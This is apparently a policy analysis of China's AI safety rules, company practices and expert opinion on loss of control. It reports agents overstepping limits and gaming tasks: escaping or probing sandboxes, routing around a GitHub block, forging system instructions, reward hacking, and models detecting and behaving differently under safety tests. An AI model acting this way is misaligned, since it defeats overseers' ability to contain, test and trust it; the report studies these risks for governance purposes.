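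Xi did not say what should happen if keeping AI under control meant falling further behind. But lower officials can quote his words when they propose safeguards. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Xi used them again in Washington in September.

China's Foreign Ministry has endorsed safeguards while rejecting American calls to slow AI down. On 14 September 2026 its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to those calls by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A day later he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The two statements are consistent if Beijing thinks it can control AI without slowing it. Brian Tse,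 the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

Chinese officials also differ among themselves. The September warning by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, came in a magazine article that described six dangers of AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists them as threats to political security, automated cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies on technology, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. Political security comes first, and AI escaping human control is not among the six, at least in that summary.

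Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, had a different worry. On 1 September she called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (here, sealed-off computer environments for testing, not regulatory sandboxes), get around safety boundaries and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A spy chief understandably looks for enemies while a technology regulator looks for faults, but the difference matters because Wang's agency writes the AI rules.

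### A medium-to-low priority

AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI. The think tank ranked that risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely to happen soon.

The think tank is probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works under the industry ministry, MIIT. The think tank had also just tested whether coding models had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and CAICT was publishing tests of coding models in 2025. The ranking most likely comes from CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on AI safety governance with a January 2026 cover date. Its preface calls AI+ a "flywheel" of development that needs a "safety core", and offers companies a plan of action because traditional management methods fit AI badly. It would be natural for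 a guide for companies already using AI to rank dangers by how soon they might occur.

Many Chinese experts also think that AGI is a long way off. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who is prominent in policy discussions, said in a December 2025 lecture that truly autonomous AGI would take 15 to 20 years, according to AI Safety in China. But in the same lecture he warned that deception by models was a growing problem and that agents would set off unpredictable chains of failure.

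If loss of control is unlikely in the near term, a government has good reason to spend this year's inspection budget on something else. But it should still start preparing, because nobody could reverse the harm and the defences could take years to develop. Waiting is even riskier if intelligence could leap suddenly, as TC260 itself describes. Some precautions against ordinary failures, such as limits on what an agent may access, would also help against a more capable system, so a government could do useful work on loss of control without calling it that.

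The ranking also predates the events of July 2026, and CAICT had begun to shift its attention before then. In February it released a new version of its safety benchmark, a set of tests for comparing models, with a new section on self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. AI Safety in China called this a marked expansion, since CAICT's published results in 2025 had covered only made-up answers and the security of coding models. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. The first results were for agents that run on phones and similar devices. These agents produced little harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

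### What binds and what advises

The Chinese documents on AI safety differ greatly in force, and those with the most about loss of control have the least.

| Document | Status | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | No specific duty; they concern content, data, security assessment and filing |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but adds no duties for developers | Signals that AI matters to cybersecurity |
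| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government guidance from the CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Names "operational loss of control"; asks developers to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour |
| TC260's framework 3.0, September 2026 | Advisory | Covers self-improvement, refusal to shut down, deception and escape from tests |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting; mandatory once in force | Depends on the final text |
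| General AI law | Scholars' drafts only | Recent proposals cover extreme risks |

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Most popular chatbots fit that description, whose wording reflects the CAC's early focus on forbidden content.

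Since then, the government has mostly added AI to existing laws. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law as a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers, even on the use of AI in cyberattacks. The first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, also cover current harms rather than frontier risks, according to the same newsletter.

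Agents have moved up the agenda faster, largely because of OpenClaw, an agent program that spread quickly through China in early 2026. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. In March, CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a phrase that drew more than a million views on one social network. These agencies were worried about leaks, bad plug-ins and misinformation, and said little about AI resisting correction. But their response shows that Chinese authorities can react to a new AI product within weeks.

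In May, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on agents. Developers are to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. Users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say over them. Reuters has called the document both guidelines and rules, and it is safest to treat it as guidance from powerful agencies. A duty to "improve" is hard to enforce, because a developer can always show some improvement and nobody has said how much is enough.

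The mandatory standard now being drafted could fix that. Tse told Reuters that it would be the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety. OhmyNews mentions an existing standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, but it is only guidance. China uses the code GB for mandatory national standards, GB/T for voluntary ones and GB/Z for guidance documents. A GB standard could require developers to prove, for example, that a human command always interrupts their agent, or it could focus on passwords and data leaks and not address the harder problem of keeping agents under human control.

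TC260's recent work is mixed evidence of how much it prioritises loss of control. In March 2026 the committee created a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting. The priorities that TC260 published days later include agent safety and guardrails, data protection and human-like chatbots, but not loss of control as a separate item. A 90-page TC260 report on agents identifies 11 threats, most of them near-term, such as leaks and unauthorised use of tools. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* also found measures in the report to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene. Those measures would be the most relevant to loss of control if the drafters of the mandatory standard borrowed from the report.

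### One model, from training to release

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a large general-purpose model, launches it as a chatbot, turns it into an agent, and then publishes the weights.

A Chinese laboratory does not need an AI licence to begin training a model, and the Interim Measures set no threshold of computing power above which it must notify the government. If the model is for a service that will be offered to the public, the Measures require the laboratory to get its training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have a legal basis for using personal information. TC260's third framework includes safety guidelines for model developers, but they are voluntary. Trial measures from 2023 also require an ethics review for some projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people could get hurt. Reviewers could in principle consider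 human control, but they look at the purpose of a project more than at what a general-purpose model turns out to be capable of.

Before launching the chatbot, the laboratory must complete its security assessment and filing. The CAC has real power at this point because it can delay a product the company wants to sell. But a model could pass the checks on forbidden content and training data without anyone testing whether it deceives evaluators. The published conditions for launching a service do not include CAICT's new tests for deception and loss of control.

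Officials admit that testing has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China urgently needs regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who says the third framework is supposed to encourage a system in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Anthropic has proposed putting outside monitors inside the laboratories, which none of these measures would do.

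If a chatbot produces illegal content after its public release, the Interim Measures require the company to stop the output, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. TC260 has also issued guidelines for grading and responding to AI security incidents, but according to AI Safety in China, they are advisory and do not explicitly address frontier risks. Companies therefore have clearer instructions for handling illegal content than for handling a model that copies itself to another server.

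When a model is turned into an agent, the May policy also applies, and it calls for ways to detect and block bad behaviour. The third framework has an appendix on managing agents throughout their life, which OhmyNews compares to the way companies manage staff. The appendix is so far only advisory. It recommends that each agent get an identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person approve high-risk actions, and that the operator of a retired agent cancel its credentials and end any processes still running. This is sensible advice, and the last step could help prevent an agent from continuing to operate after everyone thinks it has been shut down.

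Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. The Interim Measures regulate services, so another company that builds a public chatbot from the weights has its own duties under them. They do much less about someone who downloads the model, removes its safeguards and runs it privately. TC260 lists such tampering among the weaknesses of open models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models and track their spread, and want a permanent centre to do both. They think open models do not yet need urgent regulation, but warn that a jump in capability could quickly change that.

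Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why the order of these steps matters. It bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, a useful finding that came the month after the model's public release.

### The model that stays inside

Now suppose the laboratory never releases the model and uses it only to write code and run experiments for the next one. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the laboratory would not have to file the model or complete the security assessment. Ordinary laws on data and computer crime would still apply, and some work might need an ethics review. It is unclear whether the May policy covers agents that only a company's own engineers use.

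This exclusion makes much less sense for the dangers in the third framework than it did when the main worry was what a chatbot might say to the public. Recursive self-improvement would probably begin in a laboratory, with AI systems helping to build their successors. The test escapes that TC260 describes can also happen before release. China's rules are therefore weakest before release, where its own standards committee has found some of its most alarming examples.

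The gap is less serious while Chinese laboratories release their models quickly, because regulators soon see a version of what each company has. It would become more serious if laboratories began keeping their best systems in-house, as American companies do. Informal pressure may also fill part of the gap, since the CAC can summon a company's executives without relying on a specific clause. But officials can act only if they know what a company is running, and the Interim Measures place no general duty on companies to tell them.

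The United States has no general federal duty of this kind either. A 2025 California law requires the largest frontier developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The requirement is modest and leaves much of the judgement to the companies, but it covers internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out.

### Would an AI law close the gap?

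Legal scholars have written much of what such a law would need. In early 2026, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined a fourth version of their model AI law. They want developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build, to monitor, assess and take technical measures against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. These duties would apply throughout a model's life, and therefore during training and internal use, and would extend to agents. A group around the China University of Political Science and Law has also called for accountability for extreme risks. AI Safety in China notes that the two groups increasingly share members and ideas.

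The government has not promised to pass any of this. Its legislative plans in 2025 suggested no hurry, and in spring 2026 AI Safety in China still said it was unclear whether or when a general law would come. Official statements have since become slightly more encouraging. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. But such research can take years, and the Foreign Ministry does not write domestic technology law.

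The mandatory agent standard will probably arrive before a general law, because drafting of the standard has already begun. It could cover work inside the laboratories before a general law passes if it applies to any agent with access to real systems. But if it applies only to products on sale, a company could still run its most capable agents in-house without meeting it.

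## What do Chinese AI companies do about safety?

Chinese AI companies test their models heavily before release, but mostly for forbidden content, and they publish few results on dangerous abilities or loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish much more, but they are not typical of Western companies. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral are closer to the Chinese companies.

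### What the companies publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted only specific results for a named model, such as how well the model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards). According to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of the models had such a result, and only nine had one by launch.

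The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The count averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor models, and some of them predate ChatGPT. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, who have published safety reports for some of their major launches. Its more serious finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

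Chinese companies do test their models privately, because the CAC requires it. Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies must run and submit a large set of tests, which takes many hours of staff time. The overwhelming majority of that time goes on political and social content. In 2023, while regulators were working out the first approvals, companies held models back for three to six months. Chinese developers therefore know how to run a large testing programme and delay a product until it passes, but they have mostly done so for dangers that the government chose.

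Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published a full frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Many leading Western companies have. At least 12 companies had a framework by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the measures these companies usually say they intend to set up.

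A safety framework is a promise that a company can easily rewrite, as American companies have shown. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, and some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Outsiders can at least notice when a company breaks a published promise, but DeepSeek hasn't made one.

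American companies also describe their precautions in more detail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and has its strongest models try to break out of their own containment. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company made many of these changes only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Still, the account is detailed enough for an outside engineer to point out what is missing.

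### How independent experts grade them

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The table leaves out two areas, governance and information sharing.

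| Company | Country | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
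| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, which include privacy, watermarking and performance on standard safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta, xAI and Mistral there, though the reviewers credited those two ratings mostly to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. Chinese rules require a lot on current harms and very little on dangerous abilities, so the grades are roughly what one would expect from companies that do little more than the law requires.

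Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The best grade any company received was a D+, so Anthropic leads a weak field. The reviewers criticized Z.ai harshly for deferring to the government, calling this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced systems. Current rules barely cover models that stay inside the laboratory, so deferring to them leaves nobody responsible for the safety of those models.

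The index partly measures how much a company discloses. A developer that tested carefully but published nothing would get a poor grade, and Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's survey. DeepSeek's grade also predates most of the recent work described below. The difference of a hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba is negligible, but both score too far below Anthropic for limited disclosure to explain the gap.

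### What happens when outsiders test the models

Testing models directly partly makes up for companies' secrecy, because outsiders can test a model even if its developer discloses little about safety. Concordia AI does this through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which launched in 2025 and initially tracked models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score, based on benchmarks of what it could help someone do, and a safety score, based on measures such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines the two scores into a Risk Index, so a model's rated risk can rise as it becomes more capable, even if its safeguards stay the same.

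Loss of control is the hardest of the four to score because no benchmark measures whether an AI would escape. Concordia relies partly on honesty tests, reasoning that a model that misrepresents its abilities or intentions is harder to supervise. These tests are a sensible early warning, but a model could answer them honestly and still behave badly during a long task.

In Concordia's first results, from 2025, companies' risk scores did not closely track their nationality. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk scores throughout. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk, then improved. Risk scores rose sharply for xAI's Grok on loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan on biological risk.

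The results for the first quarter of 2026 are more worrying for AGI. Concordia AI reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety had stagnated, which means risk will rise if models become more capable. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes to the platform rather than the models.

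Other testers have mostly found Chinese safeguards weak. Britain's AI Security Institute found that people could get around DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by simply asking again, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The British institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the effort an attacker needs varies a great deal between models. SaferAI, which assesses companies' risk management, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* puts the model a few months behind the best American models on capability and far behind on safety.

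Chinese testers have reached similar conclusions. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2025, and AI Safety in China reports that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. This is useful evidence because CAICT has no reason to make Chinese products look bad. But most of the results it publishes are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which protects the companies because customers can learn that many models are weak but not which ones to avoid.

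The most favourable recent result is for DeepSeek. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, found large improvements in DeepSeek's version 4.1, which matched or came close to the leading closed models in several areas. The model still sometimes prioritised finishing a task over following restrictions on how to do it, and this is the problem that matters most for loss of control. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reported the result in Global Times, a state newspaper that readily prints good news about DeepSeek, but Fangcun also told the newspaper about the remaining problem.

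All these tests have a weakness that TC260 warned about in its third framework, which is that models may detect a test and behave differently. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models did this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure of test awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Good results are therefore harder to believe than bad ones, for American models as well as Chinese ones.

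### What the companies admit about their own agents

Chinese companies disclose some safety problems, but usually in technical papers that few people read. Colville reviewed those papers for 2026 in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* and found that every laboratory was struggling with reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. In 2016, for example, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets because that earned more points than finishing the race.

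Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have reported agents that cheated by using network access from inside their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test. After DeepSeek blocked access to the code-hosting site GitHub, its agent reached the site by another route. The agent also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems because more capable agents explore more aggressively.

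In a paper from late September, Alibaba's AI group compared models from several companies and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Z.ai is a competitor of Alibaba, which is a reason for some caution about the finding, but Alibaba also reported that its own Qwen3.8 tried to leave the sandbox.

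No Chinese laboratory has reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or attacking someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and no outside evaluator has found one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 left a sandbox in August, but the incident was milder than early reports suggested. AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* explains that the tester, the American start-up Frontier Security, had adapted a template from Britain's AI Security Institute and left GitHub accessible by mistake.

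The clean record is less reassuring because an escape might not become public. Since 2025, Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to tell the public either. But Hugging Face, the victim of the OpenAI attack, was the first to tell the public about it, and Colville doubts that a Chinese victim would be as free to speak. Z.ai had published a list on its website of software flaws that GLM-5.3 found, claiming that all of them were already public. It later removed the list and said future findings would appear through state databases.

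DeepSeek has disclosed the most about its agents' misbehaviour, and MiniMax has disclosed the least about sandbox escapes. DeepSeek's greater disclosure does not mean that its agents are the most dangerous. If readers punish a company for reporting its failures, other companies will learn not to report theirs, in China and elsewhere.

### Signs of change since the summer

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Anthropic took a similar approach with its Mythos model, but kept Mythos Preview out of general release altogether. Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, so giving the people who have to fix them a head start had some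 value.

Z.ai had also created the problem it was managing by training GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at finding vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two weeks is also not long to repair widely used software, and many organisations take much longer to install a fix after it is written.

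Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October, less dangerous by removing cyber-related material from the training data and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. On Moonshot's own benchmark, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, nobody has independently verified the figures. Even so, Moonshot deliberately gave up some performance, which is a bigger sacrifice than issuing a statement of concern.

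The cut was modest, since K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than the model it replaced. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model could meet that standard and still be the best hacking tool that a criminal could run at home, because the frontier includes closed models that only approved organisations can use.

Tencent also cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect these moves to draft export controls that the Ministry of Commerce published in October. The controls would ban the export of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and government networks, and might restrict the overseas use of "world-leading"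 language models. Moonshot announced its limits about a week after the draft, so fear of breaking the new rules explains them at least as well as conscience does. But Moonshot could hardly have filtered its training data in a week, so if the rules were its motive, it probably expected them before the draft was published. Z.ai's delay came two months before the draft, so it is better evidence that a Chinese company will act without a specific order.

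ByteDance has a new safety department, according to Concordia AI. The company had published little safety work for its size, and a department gives safety staff a budget and a manager. Its effect will depend on whether that manager can stop a release that the product teams want. American companies have had the same problem. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group.

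DeepSeek's public approach to safety has changed more than any other company's. The Korea Times reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Concordia has also written about DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents. Because Liang put his name to the warning, it is harder for his engineers to leave safety to the compliance office. The paper and Fangcun's results suggest that the institute's F may already be too low for DeepSeek, though the company still needs a framework and outside testers to earn a good grade.

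Academic work has grown as well. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to May 2024, and named 11 research groups that had written a substantial share of them. Their subjects included power-seeking and self-awareness in language models, so some Chinese scientists were working on loss of control well before the government said much about it. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that technical safety research in China is still growing. But papers are useful to companies only if somebody applies them, and a count of papers doesn't measure how often that happens.

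Nearly all the new limits these companies have placed on their products concern hacking. None of the companies has announced that it delayed a model because the model deceived its evaluators or resisted shutdown. This fits Concordia's finding that safeguards against misuse are improving but safety against loss of control is not. Keeping hackers away from a model is useful, but even a model trained without any malicious code could still hide its mistakes from the people supervising it.

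### Are open weights safe?

Open weights are the most visible difference between Chinese and American practice, although Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have released open models too. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that a business can run and adapt an open model without sending its data to the developer. But this also makes safety harder, because the developer cannot see what users are doing or switch the model off.

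Outside scrutiny is the best safety argument for releasing weights. Fangcun could examine DeepSeek without asking for special access, whereas researchers who study a closed model see only the workings its owner chooses to show them. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after the more restricted American models, whose safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, proved less useful, according to a Reuters report carried by The Tribune.

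Attackers also benefit from these advantages. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Researchers at Dream, another security company, found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source agents. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful open models and considers them a serious and growing threat to American national security. Criminals can use closed models too, but the owner of a closed model can close their accounts.

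Because users can train away an open model's refusals, researchers are working on models that resist tampering and on "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Critics quoted in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail to stop a determined user. Moonshot's method, filtering dangerous material out before training, should be harder to undo because somebody would have to teach the model what it never learned. But Moonshot kept ordinary programming skill, which is a large part of hacking. Li Xiaojian, who runs Fangcun, called filtering a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

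Whether a release is reckless depends mostly on what people could already do without it. An open model that is clearly worse than other free models adds little danger, and for years most Chinese releases fit that description. This justification is getting weaker now that GLM-5.3 has beaten leading American models on a hacking test.

Loss of control makes the balance harder to judge. Thousands of outsiders studying an open model might find a tendency to deceive that its developer had missed. They could then warn people, but they couldn't correct the copies already in use. The sensible course would be to let independent testers study the weights for as long as they need before the developer publishes them. Z.ai's two weeks with selected partners were a small step in that direction.

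Beijing has so far accepted the risk of open-weight releases. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably dangerous. Officials also had reasons to like these releases, which put Chinese models into products around the world and made China look generous beside American companies that keep even their older models closed. Concordia's newsletter says that the draft export controls do not mean the end of open weights. The controls could still change which models companies publish. Alibaba has not published the weights of its flagship model, which may be an early example.

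### Nationality, money or distance from the frontier?

Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a group. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says the same of American companies in general, but the institute's reviewers placed xAI below Z.ai and Alibaba. They ranked Mistral last, even though Europe has some of the strictest AI laws in the world, so being Chinese is clearly not what makes a company careless.

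The Chinese government's influence explains why the companies spend so many hours on political content, why they report incidents to officials instead of the public, and probably why Z.ai's list of flaws disappeared. It also helps explain why Z.ai and Alibaba do fairly well on current harms. If the government began asking for tests of deception and self-replication, the companies would very likely run them, because they already have the staff and are used to testing.

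Shortages of chips and money also limit safety research. Liang told investors that DeepSeek needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. A company that short of computing power will hesitate to use much of it for safety experiments. ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle outside the companies is money rather than ideology. China has hundreds of billionaires, but charities must work under the Communist Party's leadership, and hardly anyone funds independent research on AI safety. Such work is closer to a hobby in China, whereas a graduate who worries about AI can make a good career of it in San Francisco or London.

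A lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because publishing test results costs almost nothing once a company has run the test. Having more resources doesn't guarantee care either, since Meta and xAI have far more computing power than DeepSeek, yet Meta got a D+ for safety and xAI got an F.

Chinese companies' distance from the frontier fits the timing better. They began to hold back models with strong hacking abilities in the months when they first had such models, much as Anthropic had done earlier in the year. That gives some support to the view of Huawei's Eric Xu that Chinese developers feel the risks less because they are behind, but not to his conclusion that they should hurry. Even with the company's limited supply of chips, DeepSeek's agents were already forging instructions and getting around network blocks, so its engineers did not need a frontier model to see the danger.

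If Chinese companies take loss of control less seriously mainly because they are behind the frontier, they should start to take it more seriously as they catch up. Z.ai will be the company to watch, because its founder, Tang Jie, has said that its goals are superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, which TC260 urged vigilance about in September. Z.ai has shown that it will delay a model that is too good at hacking, but it has not published a plan for handling a model that starts to improve itself.

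## Would China's political system turn concern into caution?

Chinese companies mostly leave the hardest safety decisions to the government, so a lot depends on whether people who worry about AI can get it to act. Some of them are well placed to try. But China has usually restricted risky technologies only after something went wrong in public, and by then it might be too late to regain control of an AGI.

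### The scientists who are worried

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He told the World AI Conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that it would eliminate them if they did nothing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports the speech and also mentions a public letter from Xi praising Yao's scientific work, so Yao is not a dissident. In July 2026 he named three main risks from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University, 2026).

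Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes further. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one could take decades. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, includes these statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It was looking for encouraging quotations, so its list is weak evidence of how common such views are.

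Xue Lan and Fu Ying know the government better than the scientists do. Xue advises the State Council and chaired the committee that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which required AI to always stay under human control. He later co-wrote an article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of control. Fu, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, wants the great powers to leave room for work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defends open models on safety grounds.

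Other senior scientists are harder to classify. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the pause letter but later said the right response was to build stronger shields, not blunter spears. His academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

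Some people suspect that such statements are meant for foreigners. The LessWrong post *My assessment of the Chinese AI safety* argues that Chinese scientists have learned to say what Western journals like to hear, and that a sentence in a paper does not show that the country's intellectuals are worried. Logogram replies that many of the remarks come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be meant to fool Americans. That is a good answer to the charge of deception, but it does not show that the worried scientists are typical. In April 2026, 16 official scientific associations issued an initiative on governing AI whose language was much closer to the government's than to Yao's. It called for a "people-centered approach" and an open, fair and inclusive global framework, according to *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026).

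### What students and the public think

The most detailed survey covers 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's future officials and engineers. In April 2024, 80 percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm. 17 percent thought it could threaten humanity's existence, while 64 percent disagreed. 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it.

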